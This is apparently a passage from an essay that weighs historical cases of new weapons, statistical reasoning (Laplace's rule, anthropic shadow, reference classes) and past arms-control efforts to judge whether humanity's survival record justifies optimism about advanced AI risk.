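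Critics reply that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, before it fell to Hernán Cortés in 1521. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, gives the epidemic as much weight in his victory as Spanish arms and strategy. Defenders of the precedent cite Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major Indian Ocean ports for Portugal at about the same time, among people who already had some immunity to European diseases. But Albuquerque mostly took ports and did not conquer large inland states, so his case is weaker evidence than the Spanish conquests.

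Local politics mattered at least as much. Tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés, and Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists internal divisions among the main causes of both defeats. This weakens the claim that a handful of Europeans conquered two empires, but it is less reassuring when applied to AI, because people are still divided and some would probably help an AI that promised them an advantage.

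The precedent also suffers from survivorship bias, this time in favour of the pessimists. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in search of another rich empire, and four got out alive. Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 and failed. The successful conquests show that a small force can take over a large society, especially a divided one in the middle of an epidemic, but not how likely this is.

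Threatened societies also sometimes adapted in time. Māori kept improving their pā (forts), and in 1864 about 230 defenders at Gate Pā sheltered in covered trenches during a heavy British bombardment, then drove back the assault. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European suppliers, including Italy. In 1896, at Adwa, his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of some 17,000. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 Japan had built a modern army and navy and defeated Russia.

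Two of these successes did not last, and the third harmed another country. The colonial government confiscated land from the tribe that had won at Gate Pā. Italy returned to Ethiopia in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas and occupied the country for five years. Japan kept its independence, then annexed Korea in 1910. Unlike the Moriori, all three societies could get the weapons that threatened them, or learn to build defences against them, before the decisive attack.

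The optimist's last reply is that none of these conquests endangered the human species. That is true, and a good reason not to treat the Ndebele defeat as a small-scale model of human extinction. But it also means the conquests can't count as dangers the species overcame.

### Revolutions that did not arrive

Forecasters have also announced many military revolutions that came to little. Ferguson and Rogers find that commentators in every generation since the 1820s have expected some new technology to make war unrecognisable. Early examples include a steam-powered machine gun that would "render all valour useless", and later ones include railways, anaesthetic bullets, aeroplanes and precision weapons. Ferguson and Rogers use these forecasts to argue that military colleges should keep teaching history instead of replacing it with more technical training. Some of the inventions they cite, such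 as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, did change war. Their examples show that people predict revolutions too often, but not how often those predictions fail.

The US Army acted on one such forecast in the 1950s, when its leaders expected the next war to involve large numbers of small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. They replaced the regiments in each division with five "battle groups" that could spread out, so that one bomb would not destroy too many of them. Armies had already spread out their troops to survive artillery and machine guns, but the Pentomic division, as the new design was called, took this much further.

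Plummer (2025) reports in *The Case for Caution* that the battle groups were too small to keep fighting for long, that commanders could not direct so many scattered units effectively, and that battlefield nuclear weapons turned out to be politically unusable. The episode lasted nearly a decade, and by preparing in detail for a particular future, the army left itself less ready for the wars it might really have to fight. Nobody can say how the divisions would have done in a nuclear war, because none came.

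*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026, Texas National Security Review) describes more recent American examples. In 1966 the secretary of the army told Congress that engineers had solved every major problem with a planned missile defence system. The United States opened one operational site in 1975 and shut it within months. The navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires shells with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. The barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power, so the navy cancelled it in 2021. A secretary of the air force suggested that an aircraft carrying a laser to shoot down missiles might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The air force would have had to keep these aircraft circling inside enemy airspace, and the programme ended in 2011.

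Lin blames ordinary habits of mind as well as institutions. Managers compete for money by promising too much, and military culture rewards people who insist that a job can be done. The army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. RAND researchers found that its managers had felt they needed to stay positive and not dwell on problems.

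Planners also tend to believe that an advantage will last. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each missile, expecting to be the only country able to do so for a generation. The planners were right about the technology but underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up, which it soon did with larger missiles. This put both countries in more danger, because each could hope to destroy the other's land-based missiles with only part of its own and so had a reason to strike first in a crisis.

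Lin thinks people expect too much of new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for the satellite navigation system GPS because its users had not formally shown that they needed it. Some receivers still weighed eight kilograms in the 1991 Gulf War. Today nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft relies on GPS. Lin also observes that people hear little about innovations that turned out not to be worth the trouble. A list of famous weapons therefore makes it look as if most new weapons become important.

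These failures give some reason to doubt any claim that a new technology will change everything, including claims about AI. Plummer uses them to argue that the American military should not yet reorganise itself around AI, because the systems are too unreliable in combat. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote in December 2025, but his recommendations do not depend much on exactly how well it performs. He wants better computer systems, independent teams to try to break AI systems before the military buys them, and more experiments in the field. So even a sceptic about the AI revolution favours preparing for it, as long as the preparations are easy to change.

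The failed forecasts suggest that a predicted revolution may not happen, whereas the optimist's argument from past survival concerns what people do when one does. If only one predicted revolution in five is real, disaster is a fifth as likely as if all of them were, but the odds are no better once a real one has begun. AI has also got further than many of the failures, since it is already in wide use, while the rail gun, for example, never left testing.

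### The same cases counted three ways

The table below shows, for each of ten cases, whether humanity survived, whether the state or society under attack kept its independence, and whether at least 99% of the people under attack survived. The 99% threshold is arbitrary, but most of the cases are far above or below it.

| Case | Humanity survived | Society under attack stayed independent | At least 99% of its people lived |
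|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, 1519–33 | Yes | No | No, mainly because of disease |
| Muskets among the Māori tribes, 1807–37 | Yes | Some tribes did | No, about 20% died |
| Invasion of the Moriori, 1835 | Yes | No | No, over 90% had died by 1862 |
| Western warships in Japan, 1853 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maxim guns against the Ndebele, 1893 | Yes | No | No, about 3% died in battle alone |
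| Italian invasion of Ethiopia, 1896 | Yes | Yes, until 1936 | Yes |
| Artillery and machine guns in France, 1914–18 | Yes | Yes | No, about 3.5% died |
| German tanks in France, 1940 | Yes | No, until 1944 | No, over 1% had died by 1945, from all causes |
| Bombing of Japanese cities, 1945 | Yes | No, until 1952 | No, in the worst-hit cities |
| Nuclear weapons between the superpowers, since 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

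Humanity survived all ten cases. Only four of the societies clearly stayed independent, or five if the Māori tribes count as a success, and only three kept at least 99% of their people alive. People who agree on every entry in the table could therefore still call the record perfect or terrible, depending on which of these outcomes they count.

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because only the nuclear case could have come close to a "no", and a bad enough "no" would have left no survivors to compile the table. The other two columns depend heavily on which cases are included. Adding the Pentomic division and the rail gun would give two more rows of "yes" and raise the share of societies that stayed independent from 40% to 50%, even though nobody adapted to those weapons, since the nuclear battles never happened and the gun never worked. Adding ten more African kingdoms would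 push the share well below 40%. These percentages are therefore not estimates of anyone's chances. Estimating those would require choosing the cases by a fixed rule, as Butcher and Griffiths do for states, and recording which of the losses a new weapon caused.

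## What a record of survival can prove

Suppose we know only that humanity has faced four new weapons and survived each one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability for the next case. It gives a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the fifth, a higher risk than most optimists would expect.

### Laplace's rule of succession

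A picture makes the rule easy to derive. Mark a random height on a wall to represent humanity's ability to cope. Each new weapon is another random height, and humanity survives if the weapon falls below the mark. After n survivals, the mark is the highest of n + 1 heights. Humanity fails next time only if the new weapon lands above the mark, which would make it the highest of n + 2. The new height is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2) and the chance of survival is:

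(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace got there with calculus. He assumed at the start that every possible chance of survival p, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. He then weighted each value by pⁿ, the probability that it would produce n survivals in a row, and took the average:

∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated in 1902). He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

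With only four cases, the rule gives much worse odds. Humanity has survived machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear bombs, which puts the chance of failure next time at 1 in 6. Using HERO's eighteen advances lowers it to 1 in 20, which is still very high if failure means extinction. The risk also adds up. After n survivals, the chance of surviving all of the next k cases is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so after eighteen survivals, the chance of surviving all of the next nineteen is only 1 in 2.

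An optimist can object to the starting assumption. Before any evidence, the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of failure, and hardly anyone thinks the first new weapon in history had an even chance of wiping out humanity. Laplace's assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure to the real record. Someone more hopeful might instead add twenty imaginary survivals and one imaginary failure, which would put the risk at 1 in 21 before any history, 1 in 25 after the four famous weapons and 1 in 39 after HERO's eighteen. This starting point may well be right, but then most of the optimism comes from it, because the four cases barely change the estimate.

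### Tests that nobody could fail

The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, as repeated throws of one coin are. Laplace warned that if people change the coin at each throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". A new weapon is a lot like a new coin. The cases are not separate either, since much of the killing with machine guns, tanks and aircraft happened in the same two world wars.

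The weapons' heights have mostly risen over the centuries, but the picture of the wall requires them to be random. If each weapon tends to be more dangerous than the one before, the next is more likely to be the highest yet than the rule assumes. People may also have become better at coping, which would raise the mark. The rule ignores both trends, and a count of survivals can't show which is stronger.

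A bigger problem is that most of the weapons could not have killed everyone. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this matters. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first. Suppose humanity is either resilient, with a 95% chance of surviving a weapon that could kill everyone, or fragile, with a 50% chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely would update like this:

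| Evidence | Probability if resilient | Probability if fragile | Belief in resilience afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived the machine gun | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Humanity survived one weapon that could have killed everyone | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Humanity survived four such weapons | 81% | 6% | 93% |

Surviving the machine gun leaves the belief at 50%, because a fragile humanity would have survived it too. The same is true of pikes and longbows, however many such weapons we count. The optimist treats history as if it belonged in the bottom row, but even nuclear weapons belong in the middle row at best. They may not belong there either, because a full nuclear war would probably have left survivors.

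### What 77 years without a nuclear war show

The nuclear record is better evidence about a different question, which is how likely a nuclear war is in a given year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so for 77 years at least two hostile countries have been able to fight one. If the yearly risk is r and never changes, the chance of getting through 77 years is (1 − r)⁷⁷:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
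|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

Going 77 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as probable if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should therefore now be about 67% confident in the lower one. Their estimate of the chance of nuclear war over a 77-year period should fall from 31% before seeing the evidence to 23% for the next 77 years. The long peace is good news, but it reduces the estimated risk by only about a quarter.

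A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes each nuclear state as having an inclination to use its weapons and a threshold that the inclination must cross. Both change with crises, leaders and false alarms. Suppose the risk of war in October 1962 was one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate, and the other 76 years carried no risk. The chance of getting through the whole period was then 67%, almost the same as with a steady risk of 0.5% a year. Both histories fit the record equally well, but they suggest very different futures. In the first, safety depends on avoiding another crisis like the one over Cuba, while in the second the risk continues every year.

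Near misses could help tell such histories apart, since they provide information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. But Baum and colleagues decided not to calculate a probability from their sixty incidents, because experts disagree about how close each came to war. The Chatham House review found that several came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that none did.

People have read too much into long periods of peace before. Soon after the Crimean War broke out, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars were clearly becoming less frequent, because until then Britain "had remained at peace for nearly forty years" (quoted in the review *Forecasting*, 2020). Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) suggests the same caution about the decades after 1945. In its simulations, which assume that the risk of war never changes,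 there is a 62% chance of as few large wars as there were from 1940 to 2003, and a 43% chance in any century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

### The anthropic shadow

Some people think that odds of two to one are still too generous to the optimist. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine the record. Anyone who can examine it will find that no such war happened, however high the risk was, so perhaps they can learn nothing about the risk from it. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

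Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the effect using the example of a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50. People on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would then find an eruption in their past. The true risk is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest.

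If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the risk is higher than the records suggest by a factor of:

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in any estimate, based on history, of how likely a disaster is if it would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that people can't find in their own past because nobody would have survived to find them. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years. They were writing mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and noted that the distant past usually provides little information about dangers that people create.

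In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that their conclusion is wrong. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have been safe from Earth's volcanoes. Jill studies Earth's history and sees that eruptions have been rare and that none has killed everyone. She can clearly use this as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts. He could not have lived to see a fatal eruption, but that doesn't change what the facts support, so he should reach the same estimate.

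The example of the 1,000 planets is flawed because it assumes a risk of 50%, which people on a real planet would have to work out. Suppose Jack's planet has had one eruption in eleven periods, and he wants to know whether the risk per period is 50% or 1 in 11. If people have only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, they are about 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower risk. Given that they survived, a record of just one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher risk. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Jack would get the same odds if eruptions never killed anyone. Thomas argues that believers in the anthropic shadow take the 3.9 into account but overlook how much more likely survival is at the lower risk.

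How people choose their cases still matters. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher picked people who had survived. If the researcher had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, the diet would look very good. A list of famous weapons that leaves out the defeated societies has the same problem as the first sample. Thomas thinks humanity's own history is more like the second, because nobody picked this planet after seeing which planets survived.

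Thomas admits one step is controversial. Some philosophers think people should first reason as if they did not know who they were, and then treat their identity as further evidence. Someone reasoning this way has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jack in a world of ten people but a 1 in 100 chance in a world of a hundred, so learning "I am Jack" would favour histories with fewer people, including those where a disaster kept the total low. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes should not depend on how many people end up existing.

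Other critics reject the shadow without relying on this reply. One forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, considers a universe with 100 worlds where the nuclear risk is low and 100 where it is high. If the yearly risks are 0.1% and 1%, and any nuclear war kills everyone, then after 77 years people are still alive on about 93 of the low-risk worlds and 46 of the high-risk ones. A survivor who could be on any of these worlds is therefore twice as likely to be on a low-risk one, the same two-to-one ratio as before. The critics have the stronger argument, although the post *Against Anthropic Shadow* calls its own case against the effect "extremely uncertain".

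The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it seems, because nearly every outcome would have left observers. People would know if the bomb in North Carolina had exploded, and they would remember a war that destroyed a few cities, as they remember 1945. Even after a full war between the superpowers, some of the billions of survivors would know what had happened. If a nuclear war was 50% likely and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would give a correction of only half of one percent. The optimist can therefore count the 77 years as real but weak evidence.

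A long enough record of survival can be very strong evidence. In a 2019 study that Thomas discusses, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans would be about a million times as likely to survive that long if the yearly risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 1 in 14,000. This record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes because they have been a danger all along, but it is not comparably reassuring about nuclear weapons, which are about 80 years old, or advanced AI, which does not exist yet.

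### Choosing the reference class

To get a probability from history, someone has to decide which past cases AI belongs with. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Laplace's rule also works when some cases have gone badly: after f failures in n cases, the chance of another is (f + 1)/(n + 2). Different reference classes then give very different answers:

| Reference class | What counts as failure | Failures so far | Estimate for the next case |
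|---|---|---|---|
| HERO's eighteen advances | Humanity dies out | 0 of 18 | 5% |
| The four famous weapons | Humanity dies out | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Ten societies that faced new weapons | The society does not clearly keep its independence | 6 of 10 | 58% |
| Agriculture and industry | A long period of harm | 2 of 2 | 75% |

None of these percentages is a serious forecast, because people chose the cases by hand and the definition of failure changes from row to row. The table mainly shows how freely a person can choose cases and definitions to get the answer they want.

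The last row comes from *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by David Manheim. He accepts that technology has made life much better in the long run, but argues that the largest changes harmed most of the people who lived through them. Farming produced more food, but about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives followed, while rulers gained larger populations to tax and send to war. The harmful phase of the Industrial Revolution was closer to a hundred years, by his estimate. Pollution, disease and dangerous factories raised death rates in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children.

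On this view, an optimist could be right about the end result but badly wrong about the next few decades. Manheim gives two-to-one odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree there was a period when AI clearly did more harm than good. A short harmful period could still be terrible if it included a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

Manheim's evidence also has a selection problem, which he admits. To widen the list beyond agriculture and industry, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological changes in history, then asked it a leading question about whether each had done more harm than good at first. One commenter replied that electricity and the telephone helped people almost at once. Manheim lists vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration as clear exceptions to the pattern of early harm. He suggests that technologies that directly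 meet a need tend to do good from the start, while those that change production or give some groups more power tend to do harm first. This is plausible, and AI looks like both kinds, since it can help find medicines and also make a few companies or governments much stronger.

Manheim also doubts that technological revolutions are the right reference class. AI may be more like the arrival of a new and smarter species. The closest precedent is the spread of modern humans, when Neanderthals and other human species died out, though scientists still argue about why. Whichever class is right, he thinks there are so few cases, with so many differences between them, that a person's views about the differences could easily outweigh the base rate (how often something happened in that class).

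Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have the same difficulty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. A common criticism is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. Hatz answers that comparing very different things can still be useful. For example, we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a probability from it, because estimating one requires cases that are alike in the ways that matter.

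### Russell's chicken and the value of base rates

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule, after 100 days it would have put the chance of being fed the next morning at 101 in 102, and its estimate would have kept rising until the day it died.

The chicken's mistake was mainly its choice of reference class, although people usually tell this story to show that the past is a poor guide to the future. The chicken counted its own days instead of looking at what happened to other chickens on farms, which would have worried it from the beginning. An optimist who counts only the weapons that humanity survived makes much the same mistake, but we have no records of civilizations on other planets to correct it with.

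The optimist can still fairly reply that base rates usually beat unaided intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assembled a team to write a school textbook in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert, who had made the same hopeful guess, said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team finished eight years later. Forecasters now learn to start with the base rate and adjust it for whatever is special about the case, as Manheim notes.

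People who fear AI can't dismiss the whole record of adapting to new weapons and then trust a vivid story of disaster, since many vivid stories about new technology have been false. But optimists who start from the base rate have to accept that its simplest version gives a 5% to 17% chance of failure, and then adjust for the ways AI differs from earlier weapons such as the machine gun. With so few comparable cases, these adjustments will often matter more than the starting figure.

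Predictions are more reliable when they rest on an understanding of causes rather than a count of past cases. After giving his odds for the sunrise, Laplace added in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that they are incomparably higher for someone who understands why the sun rises. Nobody understands human survival nearly so well. It matters whether people survived past dangers through preparation, improvisation or luck, and a count of survivals doesn't show which.

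## Prepared and unprepared societies compared

If preparation were unnecessary, societies that prepared for a new weapon would have fared about as well as those that didn't. We can't fully isolate the effect of preparation, because countries that face the same weapon also differ in geography, wealth and luck. But aircraft and poison gas each struck both prepared and unprepared people within a few years, so we can compare how the two groups fared and allow for the most obvious differences.

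### Radar and fighter control

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. Defenders who waited until they could see the bombers would be too late. A bomber of the late 1930s flying at 200 miles an hour could cross the Channel at its narrowest point in about six minutes, while a fighter needed around ten to climb to the same height. No air force had enough fighters to patrol all day.

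British scientists found the solution partly by accident. In early 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it couldn't, but that an aircraft would reflect enough of the signal for a receiver to detect. On 26 February they detected a bomber near Daventry using signals from a BBC transmitter. By September 1939 about twenty radar stations covered the southern and eastern coasts. They sent out short radio pulses, timed the echoes, and could often detect a formation 80 miles away, which gave 24 minutes' warning of aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour.

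Radar echoes had to be turned into directions before pilots could use them. Staff at the radar stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where others combined reports from neighbouring stations into a single track for each raid. Because the radar faced out to sea, about 30,000 Observer Corps volunteers followed the bombers by eye and ear after they crossed the coast. Group commanders chose which squadrons to send up, and controllers on the ground guided the pilots by radio. The fighters also transmitted a signal for part of every minute so that the controllers could locate them.

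Much of this was older than radar. After the German raids of 1917, General Edward Ashmore had connected London's observers, guns and fighters by telephone to a control room with a large map table. The air force kept the basic design, and in 1936 it began practising interceptions at Biggin Hill with simulated radar readings, because the real stations weren't ready. Even so, on 6 September 1939, days into the war, controllers mistook British fighters for German ones, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing a pilot. Germany's main air attack on Britain began ten months later, which left time to fix such faults.

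France had a large air force but no comparable system, and relied mostly on observers who reported by telephone. On 3 June 1940 German bombers attacked airfields and factories around Paris, and about 250 people died. French commanders had learned of the plan in advance, yet many squadrons got the order to take off too late or not at all.

To benefit fully from radar, a country needed a system for acting on what it detected. German sets in 1940 were at least as good as British ones, but Germany had not yet built a national system of fighter control around them. The US Army had also adopted radar by 1941 but was still a long way from assimilating it. On 7 December an American radar in Hawaii picked up the Japanese aircraft more than 130 miles from Pearl Harbor, some fifty minutes before the first bombs fell. The operators telephoned the duty officer, who assumed the aircraft were American bombers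 due from California and told them not to worry. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

Britain had other advantages. The Channel kept German tanks away from its airfields, while France lost its war on the ground, where no fighter control system could have saved it. Britain was also poorly prepared for night raids, because its pilots could rarely find a bomber in the dark even with directions from the ground. These raids killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. So the preparations of the 1930s kept the air force fighting and made an invasion much harder, but they did far less to protect people in the cities.

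### Poison gas

The Hague conference of 1899 adopted a declaration against shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany and France both accepted it, but it failed to prevent gas attacks within the first year of the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany could argue that a cylinder was not a shell. Britain released chlorine from cylinders itself five months later.

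Soldiers improvised masks from wet cotton within days, and by 1916 the British had a good respirator. Russia was slower to supply its troops. Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical warfare officer, estimated in *Chemicals in War* (1937) that about 56,000 of 475,000 Russian gas casualties died, or 12%, compared with about 8,100 of 189,000 British casualties, or 4%. The Russian figures are rough, and the two armies did not face the same gases in the same amounts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many thousands of Russian soldiers died because their masks came late.

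In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many countries reserved the right to retaliate. Italy ratified it in 1928 but sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. The Ethiopians and the Chinese had few gas masks and could not retaliate with gas.

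In Europe during the Second World War, both sides could protect themselves against gas and retaliate with it. The British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the end of September 1938, a year before the war began. Armies on both sides kept large stocks of gas through almost six years of fighting but hardly used it in battle. The Nazis did use gas to murder millions of Jews and other prisoners, so moral revulsion at the weapon can't explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield.

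Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for Germany's restraint in gas warfare. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Masks also discouraged gas attacks by reducing what an attacker could hope to gain. Gas would have slowed German offensives as well, because they depended on horses that were hard to protect.

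Deterrence does not easily explain why both sides bombed cities, though, since each could retaliate for that too. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships. He argued that the culture of each military service mattered most. Air forces wanted to bomb and submariners wanted to sink ships, while most army officers disliked gas and had not planned to win with it. His argument fits the difference between the weapons well, but the effect of culture is harder to separate from that of gas masks, since officers saw little future in gas partly because soldiers could protect themselves.

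The law probably helped by providing a clear line. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, but not "only a little gas". Even so, in July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on Germany, and they talked him out of them on practical grounds. The comparison with Ethiopia and China suggests that the ban did little for people who had neither protection nor a way to retaliate. Preparation is the best single explanation of the difference, although it meant preparing to use gas as well as to survive it. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying mustard bombs for possible retaliation. The leaking gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

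### Two attempts at early control

Protection and retaliation both leave the weapon in existence. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have prevented every government from having the atomic bomb. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Countries that broke the rules would have been punished and could not have vetoed the punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the controls were working.

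The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto in the United Nations, where the United States had far more friends, and was already building its own bomb with the help of spies. The researchers Hatz reviewed attribute the plan's failure to causes including growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and manoeuvring within American politics. One of their studies concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

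Even a very early plan can be worth making. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, two of the researchers in Hatz's review, regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening, when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive. Toby Ord notes that spies passed the main ideas of even the wartime bomb project to a rival. He concludes that an AI company that leaves its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system will have little time to do it before rivals catch up.

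The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 achieved much more. It banned developing, producing and storing biological weapons, and almost every country has since joined. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. But the convention had no inspectors, and soon after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

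Some Soviet scientists had assumed that the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and without inspections they had no good way to find out. The 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles did provide for inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. The biological convention was still better than nothing, because it made biological weapons illegitimate enough that the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and no government today openly claims a right to have them.

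### Does control work better after a weapon has spread?

The failures of 1915 and 1946 seem to support Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College. Writing about AI systems that make lethal decisions on their own, they argue that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping terrible weapons. They think people do better at governing a weapon after it has spread, especially when both rivals have it.

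Hill and Gerras think autonomous weapons are coming regardless of what anyone prefers, because human judgement has biological limits and future battles will move too fast for a person to approve each decision. They expect Russia and China to want these weapons because both countries have shrinking working-age populations, fear the United States, and have reason to distrust their own soldiers. They therefore think arms control will probably fail to stop the weapons but could still prevent a costly and dangerous arms race. In their view, the United States should build the weapons, test them strictly against the best human experts, and train a new generation of arms control specialists at the same time. They believe it has to negotiate from strength, and they accept the paradox that it may need to "enable the robot apocalypse" to avert it.

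This argument is about when and how to prepare, and it does not support the view that preparation is unnecessary. The historical claim behind it, offered without cases, is about half right. Gas fits it well, since the ban of 1899 failed and restraint held in Europe once both sides were armed and protected. Nuclear weapons fit too. But acting after the weapon had spread was not enough with biological weapons. Both superpowers had them by the 1960s, yet the 1972 convention had no way to check compliance and did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating on a huge scale.

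Governments have also controlled at least one weapon early. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. This was an easy case because armies had little need for these lasers, and AI looks much harder. Still, the ban shows that early control can work when a weapon offers little advantage and it is clear what is banned.

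The larger problem is the harm a weapon can do before governments learn to regulate it. They learned to regulate gas after it had killed about 90,000 soldiers, and nuclear weapons after the Cuban crisis. Hill and Gerras partly allow for this, since they want arms control to develop alongside the weapons. Their rule also assumes that each side controls its own systems, so it offers little guidance on a loss of control.

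### Preparing for the wrong war

Preparation can also fail by being too specific. British planners calculated in 1937 that bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war. It killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Because the planners expected short daytime raids, many public shelters had no beds and few toilets, but people had to spend entire nights in them. Nobody needed the gas masks, and some of the workers who had packed asbestos into the filters later died of cancer. We can't be certain that the masks were a waste, since they may have helped deter gas attacks.

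France prepared thoroughly for a repeat of the First World War. It built the Maginot Line, a belt of forts along the German border. The forts mostly held, but the Germans went around them through the Ardennes. On 16 May 1940, Churchill asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his reserve was, and Gamelin answered that there was none. Gamelin had sent the army that might have served as a reserve towards the Netherlands.

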